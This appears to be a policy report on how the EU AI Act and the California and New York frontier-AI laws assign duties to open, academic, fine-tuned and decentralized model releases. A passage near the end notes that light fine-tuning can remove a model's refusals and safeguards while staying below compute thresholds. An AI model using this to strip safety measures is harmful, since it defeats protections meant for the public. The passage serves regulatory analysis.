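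The state laws would give a different result if BigScience had trained its model with more than 10^26 FLOP. In New York, the collective would probably be the frontier developer, since more than a thousand people working on one model are a group acting in concert. Hugging Face could also be one if its staff launched the training run. California's law doesn't define "person," and Hugging Face seems the more likely developer there because it is the easiest legal person to identify among those who started the work.

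### Apertus

The EU's template for the summary of training content begins with the provider's name, and the Swiss project has not given the same name each time. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin that reviews these summaries, lists the provider of the first Apertus as the "Swiss AI Initiative". The summary for Apertus 1.5, which the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) updated in July, names that institute. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the announcement of the same model, credits the release to EPFL, ETH Zurich and the computing centre CSCS.

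These names overlap heavily, since the Swiss AI Initiative describes itself as led by EPFL and ETH Zurich, and CSCS is part of ETH Zurich. Under the Commission's rule, the provider is probably the institute if it can act for the project in its own right, and otherwise the two universities as joint coordinators. The project's entry on the form is good evidence but doesn't bind the Commission.

The funders are further from the definition of a provider. Swisscom (2025), the Swiss telecommunications company, lists more than 10 million GPU-hours from CSCS, money from the ETH Board (which supervises both universities), and contributions from strategic partners, including Swisscom. This support does not make a funder a provider, but Swisscom would become one if it had the universities train a model for it and released that model under its own brand.

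So far the uncertainty has had no consequences for the project. On the form for Apertus 1.5, the box for an authorised representative in the EU contains only the template's note that the question applies to providers outside the Union. Open-source releases are exempt from appointing a representative, but a successor trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would lose the exemption, and a party with legal authority would have to sign the appointment. The project would then need to settle who the provider is, preferably before training began, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise that early.

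The word "nongovernmental" in New York's law would probably exclude two universities that belong to the Swiss federal government. The exception for academic research wouldn't help them, because it covers only New York institutions. California's presumption exists to protect the state's own sovereign powers, so a foreign public university would have a weaker claim to it than the University of California.

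### Project Tapestry

Among active projects, Tapestry is the one whose developer is hardest to identify. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched it in 2026 to train large open models jointly. Each partner trains a shared base model on its own data and computers and sends back only the changes to the weights. The core merges these changes into an improved base and sends it out for the next round.

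AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports a first result from 1 September. Organisations in three countries, among them BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia, trained and tuned shared models across four sites without moving any training data. With total training held constant, halving the number of times the sites merged updates made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates.

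The project advertises training "with no single authority over the run", but the same plan calls for "centralized technical integration". The merging experiment shows that integration is as much a part of making the model as the local training is. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), participants at a planning meeting in Paris in May discussed letting maintainers review each contribution and undo individual ones. A body with that power decides what goes into the model, so under the EU rule it would probably be the coordinator, despite the project's claim about authority.

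When the project reported its September result, it had not yet settled which body would run the merging and publish the base. The Paris report mentions a path toward hosting the organisation within the AI Alliance's nonprofit structure. The project's roadmap lists "initial governance & entity" in the stage for September 2026, which it marks as active. If the AI Alliance runs the merging and publishes the base, it is the likely provider. If the partners set up a new legal entity to do both, that entity would be the provider. If the merging rotated among partners and each published its own copy, the Commission might have to treat the whole consortium as the provider.

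Partners may also adapt the base into versions that they own and control. Whether a partner becomes the provider of its version depends mostly on how much further training it does.

In New York, the partners are probably a group acting in concert, but the act might not cover some of them on their own. Stony Brook University, a member, is a public university in New York state, so the act doesn't cover it, at least for academic research. Among the other members, Monash is also a public university, and Flower Labs and Aitomatic are companies. The act doesn't settle whether a group of companies and public bodies counts as "nongovernmental".

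The revenue of a developer's affiliates counts toward the states' $500 million threshold. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. Several of the AI Alliance's leaders work for IBM, which earns far more than $500 million, but shared staff alone wouldn't make IBM an affiliate. If IBM had the power to appoint the board of the entity that trained the model, its revenue could count, and the project would then have to publish a safety framework and could face fines.

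### A student group with no legal form

Suppose a dozen students use donated cloud time to train a language model with 8 billion parameters. After about 2.1 trillion tokens, the training passes 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission would probably treat the model as general-purpose.

In the EU, the provider is probably whoever runs the project, here one or more individuals. The Commission could also treat the group as an "other body". Either way, the students would be personally responsible if the group had no assets. The university would become the provider if it had commissioned the model and published it under its own name. A supervisor, a university repository account and a grant in the university's name would all make it more plausible that the university is the provider.

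If the students' run reached frontier scale, New York would treat them as a group acting in concert. The academic exception covers colleges doing research, not students working on their own initiative, though it might cover a project inside a faculty lab. California would treat the individuals who started the run as the developer.

### When the responsible party cannot do the testing

None of these definitions depends on whether the party can do the required testing. A coordinator with no budget, specialists or copy of the weights can be responsible for the full evaluation the EU requires for a systemic-risk model, while partners that have all three may have no testing obligations.

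BigScience had no fund to hire biosecurity experts. A similar project above 10^25 FLOP could run automated tests on its supercomputer if its grant of computing time allowed it, but if Hugging Face were the provider, it would have to pay for the experts itself or persuade the partners to share the cost.

In a project like Tapestry, the coordinator that merges the weights can test the merged model, but it never sees the sensitive local data and can't check for itself what went into the training. Every partner also receives each new version of the base, so the coordinator can't stop one of them from posting it online before the tests are finished. A coordinator without the weights couldn't evaluate the model, and its only safe course would be to keep the release off the EU market until a partner gave it access.

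A consortium agreement could deal with most of this before training starts. It would need to

- name one legal person as provider and, for the American laws, as frontier developer;
- give that party the final weights and sole control of the release account, and bar the other partners from publishing any version before testing ends;
- oblige each partner to report its compute as it goes, because the EU's two-week deadline for notification depends on the total;
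- reserve money and computer time for testing, with each partner's share fixed;
- say who can stop a release after bad results, and who answers incident reports once the project has disbanded.

Tapestry has the beginnings of such an arrangement. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site describes a provisional work group called Evaluation Certification, which will define the evidence that models and participants must produce before the project accepts claims about capability or safety. As described, the group's role covers claims but not releases, so a partner that made no safety claim might not need its approval. The partners could close that gap by requiring the group's approval before publication.

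Such an agreement doesn't bind the Commission or the state authorities, which can pursue someone other than the named party if the facts show that someone else coordinated the project or trained the model. But the agreement affects those facts, because it determines who holds the weights, whose name goes on the release and who decides when to publish. It also gives the named party a claim against a partner that withheld its share of the money or leaked the model early.

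Someone has to be able to sign it, and BigScience itself could not. Tapestry plans a small base model by the end of 2026. Any frontier-scale run would come in the summer of 2027 or later and depends on money and computers, so Tapestry's partners still have time to write testing into its founding documents before such a run begins.

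## When a free or academic release is exempt

A project may know who its provider or frontier developer is and still have no obligations, because the law exempts some releases. The EU's AI Act applies only to models that someone places on the market. It also excludes some scientific research and waives some paperwork for open-source models. New York exempts colleges in the state that are doing academic research. For a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, only the market requirement and the research exclusions could remove the EU's testing duty, and it is uncertain whether either exempts a model that anyone can download.

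### The commercial-activity test

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. Giving a model away therefore doesn't exempt it. But if the release isn't part of any commercial activity, the model hasn't legally been placed on the market, and its publisher isn't a provider.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models refer to its handbook on EU product law, the *Blue Guide* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), which was written with products such as toys, lifts and machinery in mind. The *Blue Guide* defines commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. A nonprofit can operate in such a context, depending on how regularly it supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the nonprofit's intentions. Charities and hobbyists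 who supply products only occasionally should in principle fall outside this definition.

A volunteer collective has a decent case for being treated like a hobbyist. BigScience, for example, had no bank account and sold nothing. Whether a product falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also depends on commercial activity. According to inno3's *Open source and AI*, one of that law's recitals treats publishing software on a public repository as not commercial in itself. If "commercial activity" means the same in the AI Act, uploading weights isn't commercial in itself either. The European Parliament once wanted the AI Act to address this explicitly. Under a draft recital reproduced by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, posting open-source components on open repositories would not have counted as placing them on the market.

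That was only a draft. The European Commission now gives nearly the opposite example, in which someone who first uploads a model to a public hub for download in the EU has placed it on the market. The Commission adds that its examples need to be read case by case and in line with the Blue Guide, which leaves some room for hobbyists.

Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that commercial activity includes anything done in a professional context. They point out that the Act allows public authorities and individuals to be providers, and that it separately exempts people who use AI for non-professional purposes. State-aid law offers some support, because the EU's Court of Justice treats a nonprofit's offer as economic if it competes with offers from businesses (Lexxion, *Even the Catholic Church Is not Absolved from State Aid Rules*).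 A free model with 70 billion parameters competes with models that companies sell. However, the court was deciding which organisations count as "undertakings", which is a different test from commercial activity under the AI Act.

The Act's exemption for open-source models is another argument for the broad reading, because the exemption would seem unnecessary if free releases were never on the market. But it would still be useful to companies such as Alibaba, which also release weights for free.

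The Blue Guide's factors probably matter more than whether a project calls itself academic or nonprofit. A student group that uploads one model and moves on has the best claim to be outside the Act. Ai2 has paid staff and publishes a series of models, so its supply is regular. The Apertus team followed its first model with version 1.5 within a year, and its backers include a telecommunications company. BLOOM looks like a hobbyist project only if BigScience is the provider. If the provider is Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models, it would have to argue that it released BLOOM outside any business context. Covenant AI paid its participants in rewards, which also looks more like business than volunteering.

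A project outside Europe can also argue that it never supplied the EU market. Under the Blue Guide, a seller isn't targeting EU buyers just because its website is accessible there. Authorities look at signs such as delivery, payment options and languages. These signs are hard to apply to a free download, since nobody pays or ships anything, so the project shouldn't count on them. It could instead explicitly rule out use in the EU. If a developer first supplies a model outside the EU on those terms and a company later builds it into a product for the EU, the Commission treats that company as the provider.

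### The research exclusions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models built and put into service only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Recital 25 (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer) gives respect for the freedom of science as the reason. Recitals explain a law but aren't binding by themselves.

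A university that trains a model and studies it in its own lab is clearly covered. Wernick and Meding argue that the protection can end when the university posts the weights, and the Commission's guidelines, which came out a month after their paper, strengthen the argument. It runs as follows:

1. Article 2(6) covers models that someone develops and "puts into service". The Act uses that term for supplying a system directly to its first user, or for using it oneself. Keeping a model in the lab or handing it to a research partner fits the definition, but offering it to the whole world is a different act, which the article doesn't mention.
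2. Research must also be the model's sole purpose. Under a permissive licence, a company can download the weights and build a customer service chatbot with them, so the publisher can hardly claim that the model exists only for research.
3. Article 2(8) has no such condition about purpose, but it protects work on a model only until the model reaches the market.
4. By the Commission's example, a first upload to a public hub puts the model on the market, so the protection ends with the upload.

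The separate research exclusions for general-purpose models don't change the result much. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, so this exclusion ends at the same point as Article 2(8). Recital 109 is broader and would exempt people who develop models for scientific research, but it isn't binding. Wernick and Meding also doubt whether Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover general-purpose models at all, because both refer only to "AI models".

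Their case is weak where they suggest that uploading a model may not count as research. They rely on the Oxford dictionary, which defines research as systematic investigation. But they also note that the main machine learning conferences encourage authors to publish their models, and other scientists often can't check a claim about a model without having it. EleutherAI's Pythia models, for example, are useful to researchers because anyone can download them.

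The contrary reading starts from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom of science. Recital 25 also states that the Act shouldn't otherwise affect scientific research before a model reaches the market. On this view, the Act doesn't regulate academic publishing because it doesn't mention it, and a scientist who shares a model isn't engaged in commerce. Some lawyers add that the Act is a product safety law and that research results aren't products. Wernick and Meding reply that the legislators already protected science through specific exclusions, which don't mention publication, and that the Act also protects fundamental rights, which product safety law normally doesn't.

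The dispute over Article 2(8) is about whether an upload counts as a commercial activity. If it does, the exclusion ends. If it doesn't, the model is never placed on the market and the exclusion continues, but the publisher doesn't need it because they aren't a provider. Article 2(6) could change the outcome only if a court read "put into service" to include publication, and even then a model under a permissive licence would have trouble meeting the sole-purpose condition.

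Researchers can try to meet that condition by restricting who uses the model. Wernick and Meding recommend stating that a model is for research only, limiting access to researchers and making downloaders accept that any other use changes its purpose. They concede that this fits general-purpose models poorly. A research-only licence also disqualifies a model from the open-source exemption. If a university relied on the restriction and it was found insufficient, the university would have to complete paperwork that a permissive licence would have spared it.

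The exclusions protect testing before release. The Blue Guide doesn't treat handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market. By the same logic, a project may be able to send unreleased weights to outside evaluators without becoming a provider.

More guidance may come, as the Commission has acknowledged requests for clarity on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and product development, in a statement reposted by EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Guidance on pre-clinical research wouldn't necessarily settle whether a university's release of a language model is exempt.

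### The open-source exemption

If a model is on the EU market, its provider may still qualify for the exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). The exemption removes the two documentation duties and, for providers outside the EU, the duty to appoint an EU representative. The legislators reasoned that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use is already transparent. But an open release may reveal little about the training data, so the requirements for a copyright policy and a public summary of training content still apply.

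The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must not make money from access to the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. That information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its abilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a system. The Commission's guidelines sort common terms and practices roughly as follows.

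| Licence term or practice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developers | Allowed |
| Users must share modified versions on the same or comparable terms | Allowed |
| The provider verifies users for security, without unfair discrimination | Allowed |
| The provider sells optional support or a premium version | Allowed |
| Only research or noncommercial use is permitted | Exemption lost |
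| Companies above a certain number of users need another licence | Exemption lost |
| Academics use the model free, companies pay | Exemption lost |
| The only access is through the provider's own site, which charges or carries paid advertising | Exemption lost |
| Users must hand over personal data for purposes beyond the model's security | Exemption lost |

Covenant-72B probably meets the no-payment condition, because its users pay nothing for the weights and its rewards go to people who help train the model. A university could more easily fail the condition, for example by requiring an email address for each download and using the addresses for publicity.

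BLOOM's licence is a harder case because it has 13 restrictions on use. The Commission generally accepts only restrictions that ensure credit and sharing on comparable terms, but it also accepts safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate to the risk, rest on objective criteria and not single out particular groups of users.

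BigScience wrote its restrictions to prevent harm, so the licence has a fair chance of qualifying. But each restriction would have to meet the Commission's conditions, and the model could lose its exemption if one went too far. A ban on using a model to hurt people is easy to defend, but a ban on a whole field of use, such as medicine or policing, would be harder to defend because it also stops harmless work. BLOOM's provider should not assume that it is exempt. If it isn't, it would have to produce technical documentation by August 2027. BigScience has already published much of what that would contain, so the work would be modest, although someone would have to take it on years after the volunteers finished.

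A systemic-risk model can't use the exemption, and the exemption never removed the testing duty. This is because publishing a model's weights can substitute for a document describing the model, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

### New York's exception for colleges

The RAISE Act's exception covers colleges in New York only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research, but it covers Empire AI unconditionally. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 differed in two ways.

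An early print of the bill on the New York State Senate's website exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, without requiring them to be in New York. Stanford would have qualified under that wording, but it doesn't under the enacted text.

Under the 2025 bill, if someone transferred all the intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient would become the "large developer" and take on the duties. Baker McKenzie's summary shows that this rule was still in the bill when it passed. The rule would have prevented a company from having a university train a model under the exemption and then taking ownership without taking on the duties.

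The transfer rule, which made a buyer the developer, was repealed in 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the 2025 article with one that omits the rule. The closest remaining requirement is that large frontier developers renew a disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes.

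If a university trains a model and sells it, the act may cover neither the university nor the buyer. The buyer didn't train the model or initiate its training, so on the plain wording it isn't a frontier developer unless it does enough training of its own. The university may be exempt. The state's best argument would be that training a model in order to sell it isn't academic research. The act doesn't define academic research, so a court would have to decide.

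The lost rule would have made little difference to open-weight releases. A university that posts weights under an open licence gives everyone permission to use them but normally keeps its copyright, so it doesn't transfer all its rights to anyone. The more important question for such a release is whether publishing a model for commercial use still counts as academic research. The words "to the extent" suggest that a court could exempt the university's experiments and still apply the act to the public release.

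The exception also covers only the college, not its partners. If Columbia and a startup together trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, Columbia might be exempt while the startup still had a frontier developer's duties.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* both note that California has no equivalent. A private university there would be a frontier developer on the same terms as a company. To be exempt, a public university would have to rely on the uncertain argument that it isn't a "person".

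### A university posts a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a private university in New York trains a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, and uploads the weights to a public hub. The licence lets anyone use them for any purpose, and the university charges nothing.

The university has paid staff, its public release invites commercial use, and its model competes with paid ones, so the Commission would probably treat the upload as commercial and the university as a provider. The university could answer that this was a single release by a charity, with no business behind it and no effort to reach Europeans. If it won, the EU Act wouldn't apply to it, and it would have no legal duty to test.

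The research exclusions cover the university's work up to the upload, including any testing by outside evaluators. After the upload, the Article 2(6) exclusion no longer applies because the licence allows any use, and the Article 2(8) exclusion no longer applies if the upload was commercial.

The licence meets the conditions of the open-source exemption, but the exemption doesn't apply because the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The university must meet the full set of EU duties, including testing, and needs a representative in the EU.

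The university's one way back to the lighter regime is to argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve. It considers benchmark scores and how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. If the largest runs of 2026 use around 3 × 10^27 FLOP, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies, the university's model took less than 1% of that. With benchmark scores well below those of the leading models, the university would have a serious argument.

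The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, and the duties continue while it decides. The university would therefore want a decision before it uploads anything. If the Commission agreed, the systemic-risk duties would end and the open-source exemption would apply again, so the university would need only the copyright policy and the training summary. It would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially.

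The university doesn't need New York's exemption for academic research, because the model used a fifth of the compute at which the state's law begins to apply. California's law doesn't apply for the same reason. A successor trained with more than five times as much compute would cross both thresholds. New York would then exempt the university to the extent that the project was academic research, but California would not.

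The university can ask the AI Office how the Commission will interpret "commercial activity". The Office encourages providers to consult it informally during training, when the university can still change the licence, budget for testing or decide not to publish the weights.

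## When fine-tuning makes someone a new developer

Most universities and hobbyists who publish a model have fine-tuned one that somebody else trained. Treating them all as providers would require EU paperwork from thousands of people who had barely changed a model, but exempting them all would let a company make an open model far more capable without taking on any obligations. The European Commission sets the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. The California and New York laws set no such threshold, and their wording leaves it unclear whether a university that lightly tunes a very large model becomes a frontier developer.

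### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when changing a model makes someone its provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the Commission uses as an indicator whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

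The rule applies only to people independent of the original provider. Further training by the original provider counts toward the same model's total, so the Apertus team could cross 10^25 FLOP by training its existing model with about 50% more compute.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original took. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

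- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25);
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

The lower figure is very low for a large model. A third of the compute used to train Apertus is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 67 times as much. If a publisher keeps its training compute secret, its users can therefore become providers after much less fine-tuning compute.

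A modifier who becomes a provider has the ordinary duties only for the modification. The documentation describes what changed, and the copyright policy and training summary cover only the added data. A university that released the modified model under a qualifying open-source licence wouldn't have to provide the documentation. None of this relief applies to models with systemic risk. If the original is one, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full Article 55 duties, including testing.

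The one-third indicator leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. A model's total includes the compute that trained the weights it started from, so if a lab adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to an open model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. The lab added only 31% of the original compute, so the indicator doesn't make it a provider, and the original provider didn't make the larger model. The European Commission could still pursue the lab, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third.

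### A hobbyist's fine-tune

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Apertus, with its 70 billion parameters, on one billion tokens of text. The usual formula gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 0.006% of the 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the original. Both runs train the same number of parameters, so the hobbyist can also compare token counts instead of FLOP. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the hobbyist would reach the threshold after about 5 trillion, or 5,000 times the planned amount. Hardly any hobbyists, and few university labs, could train on that many tokens.

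### Which compute counts

The shortcut fails when a project uses much of its compute for something other than reading text. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. It uses a broader count for systemic-risk models and for deciding whether a model is one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a paper from February 2025, inferred from a recital that fine-tuning likely counts toward the 10^25 threshold, and the guidelines confirmed this in July. The guidelines sort other kinds of work as follows.

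| Computing work | In the broad count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the existing weights that a model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training reward models, which score a model's answers during training | No |
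| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training. If a lab generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. If the data is publicly accessible, the lab counts none of that compute, which favours open projects that publish their data. Compute used for evaluations is also excluded, so thorough testing can't push a project over a threshold.

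Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement, so a modifier near the one-third threshold could make an honest estimate and still be wrong about whether they exceed it.

### INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2

Reinforcement learning can take far more compute than the hobbyist's run. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the ones that scored well. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid et al., 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect used it on an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air, with 512 NVIDIA H200 chips for two months. That is about an eighth of the GPU-hours that Apertus took, so a well-supported university could attempt something similar.

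The base model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 12 billion active parameters. Its developers, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, report in *GLM-4.5* (2025) that they trained the larger GLM-4.5 model on 23 trillion tokens. If they trained GLM-4.5-Air on as many, it took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the one-third threshold is 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Prime Intellect began with ordinary fine-tuning. The first stage went once through 217 billion tokens, about 1% of the original's 23 trillion. The reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because Senghaas and colleagues don't give the total number of training steps. The cluster's size and running time set a ceiling. The H200's peak speed is the same as that of the older H100, which the Commission puts at 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed for 60 days, the cluster would have performed

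512 × (60 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach only 5% to 20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning. That gives 1.3 × 10^23 to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% to 32% of the original.

The true share is probably well below 32%, because the two months also included trial runs. In the main reinforcement learning run, 44 of the 60 machines only generated attempts, and the other 16 updated the weights. The guidelines don't address whether generating attempts counts as contributing directly to updates. If it doesn't, the share falls to roughly 2% to 8%. INTELLECT-3 stays under the threshold either way, but a similar run three or four times as long might not.

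Prime Intellect also benefited from the published token count. If nobody had been able to estimate the original model's compute, the threshold would have been 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and even the lowest estimate here, 3.5 × 10^22, would have exceeded it.

Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, far exceeds the one-third threshold. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continuing the pretraining of Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 on a mix of mostly code, then applying large-scale reinforcement learning. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. Cursor would then have used about three times the original's compute, nine times the level at which a modifier becomes a provider. The executive didn't explain what he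 was counting, but the margin is wide enough that a different method would be unlikely to change the result.

Composer 2 may even be a systemic-risk model. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so if it was trained on more than about 13 trillion tokens, its training took over 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Composer 2's total would then be four times that, or more than 10^25 FLOP. GLM-4.5, which has the same number of active parameters, was trained on 23 trillion tokens.

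Synthetic data will matter more in such cases. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for a successor built on the same base (*Introducing Composer 2.5*). If the tasks are private, the compute used to generate them belongs in the broad count.

### California and New York: whose compute?

California counts compute from the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a single threshold. The text in Counsel Stack refers to modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) both read the threshold this way. New York's definition, as reproduced by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, is nearly identical.

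This works well for a company that keeps training its own model. It is less clear what happens when someone else does the fine-tuning. Suppose a company releases the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a university uses 4 × 10^20 FLOP to tune it to answer medical questions and uploads the result.

The argument that the university is a frontier developer starts from the definition of a frontier model. The tuned model is a foundation model, and its total compute includes the original training run, so it exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, and the statute includes it in the compute total, so the university has trained a frontier model. The definition of "frontier developer" also refers to this way of counting for its compute threshold.

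The argument that the university is not a frontier developer rests on the words "the person has" in the definition. A frontier developer must have trained a frontier model, and the definition also requires that "the person has" used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of compute. The university used about 0.0002% of the model's total compute, and the company used the rest. If other people's compute counted, those words would add nothing, and every hobbyist who uploaded a fine-tuned copy of a frontier-scale model would be a frontier developer.

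The case against treating a fine-tuner as a new developer is stronger when the fine-tune is light, but accepting it opens the same gap as when partners split a joint training run. If one lab trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated lab adds 3 × 10^25, the finished model is above the threshold, but neither lab is a frontier developer.

Even if the university were a frontier developer, a light fine-tune might not require a transparency report. New York requires the report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and a small change to the model's medical answers is probably neither. But if the university also had more than $500 million in revenue, it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a safety framework. In New York, unless the academic exception covered it, it would also have to pay a share of the supervising office's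 costs and file a disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day it failed to file.

### Does compute track the change in risk?

The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but it defends the one-third rule. It expects a modification of that size to change a model noticeably and to use enough new data to justify a new copyright policy and training summary. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. It adds that a relative threshold treats large and small models alike, because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission accepts that few modifications may qualify today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

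Some evidence suggests that more compute brings more ability. INTELLECT-3's benchmark scores were still rising when its reinforcement learning ended. Cursor's researchers gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after the extra pretraining generally did better in the reinforcement learning.

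Both results compare different amounts of the same kind of training. They don't show that a modification using little compute has little effect, and INTELLECT-3, a modification below the one-third line, suggests otherwise. On all six benchmarks Prime Intellect ran, it beat the original company's own fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air. It scored 88% against 82% on a mathematics competition and 69% against 62% on coding problems, though only 74% against 73% on graduate-level science questions. On the mathematics and coding tests it also beat the full GLM-4.5, which is three times its size.

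Much smaller runs can also teach a model a new skill. To check their training tasks, Senghaas and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 884 examples of web research, then ran 122 steps of reinforcement learning, about 62,000 attempts in all. The model's average score rose during training. If each attempt had used 30,000 tokens, the total would be under 2 billion. The small language models in the Commission's annex were trained on 3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens, so this run would come to less than 0.1% of the original compute. The experiment shows that a model can gain useful abilities with hundreds of times less compute than the threshold. It doesn't show that a small run could teach weapons design, since web research is a harmless skill that the model could practise with automatic scoring.

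Compute is an even worse guide to whether fine-tuning has removed a model's safeguards. In the experiment on GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat, a small dataset was enough to undo them. Those models date from 2023, so the result can't show how well newer safeguards hold up. But removing refusals takes much less training than adding knowledge, so a rule based on compute will tend to miss it. The hobbyist with a billion tokens could remove a model's refusals and stay far below the one-third threshold.

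The Commission's reasoning about foreseeability partly answers this. If the original provider can't foresee very large modifications, it can presumably foresee small ones, and a provider of a systemic-risk model should include those in its own risk assessment. But below 10^25 FLOP, the original provider has no duty to assess systemic risk. If someone removed the refusals from Apertus and posted the result, neither that person nor the Swiss universities would have had to test for the consequences.

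Some researchers would judge modifications by type. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats system prompts, minor fine-tuning and connecting a model to a document store as insubstantial changes. Substantial changes would include heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). Both a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and a student who runs a tiny experiment with human feedback would be making substantial changes. Someone would still have to decide where minor fine-tuning ends, and people who remove safeguards to cause harm are unlikely to file documentation.

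Regulators could also place the duty on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) includes among its options rules that would require the original developer to prevent fine-tuning that exceeds a set amount of compute or degrades safeguards, and to withdraw access from customers who break the limits. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could enforce such rules, but a university that has published its weights could not.

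## How decentralized training works and who controls the release

Whoever holds a model's weights can test the model and decide when to publish it. In decentralized training, dozens of parties may hold the weights at once. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one central body coordinates computers at distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them.

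By that definition, none of the main runs so far has been fully decentralized. In each, one organisation wrote the code, chose the data and controlled the official copy of the weights, so it could have tested the model before releasing it. But in the largest run with published figures, people outside the organisation had complete copies of the weights before the official release.

### Why training normally needs fast links

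Most large models are trained with data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and reads a different share of the text. It then computes a gradient, which lists how each parameter should change to predict that text better. The gradient is as long as the model. The machines exchange and average their gradients, then apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. A run repeats this many thousands of times, and no machine can start the next step until the exchange is over.

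The fastest dedicated links in data centres carry 3.2 terabits per second, while the sites in the INTELLECT-1 training run were connected at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

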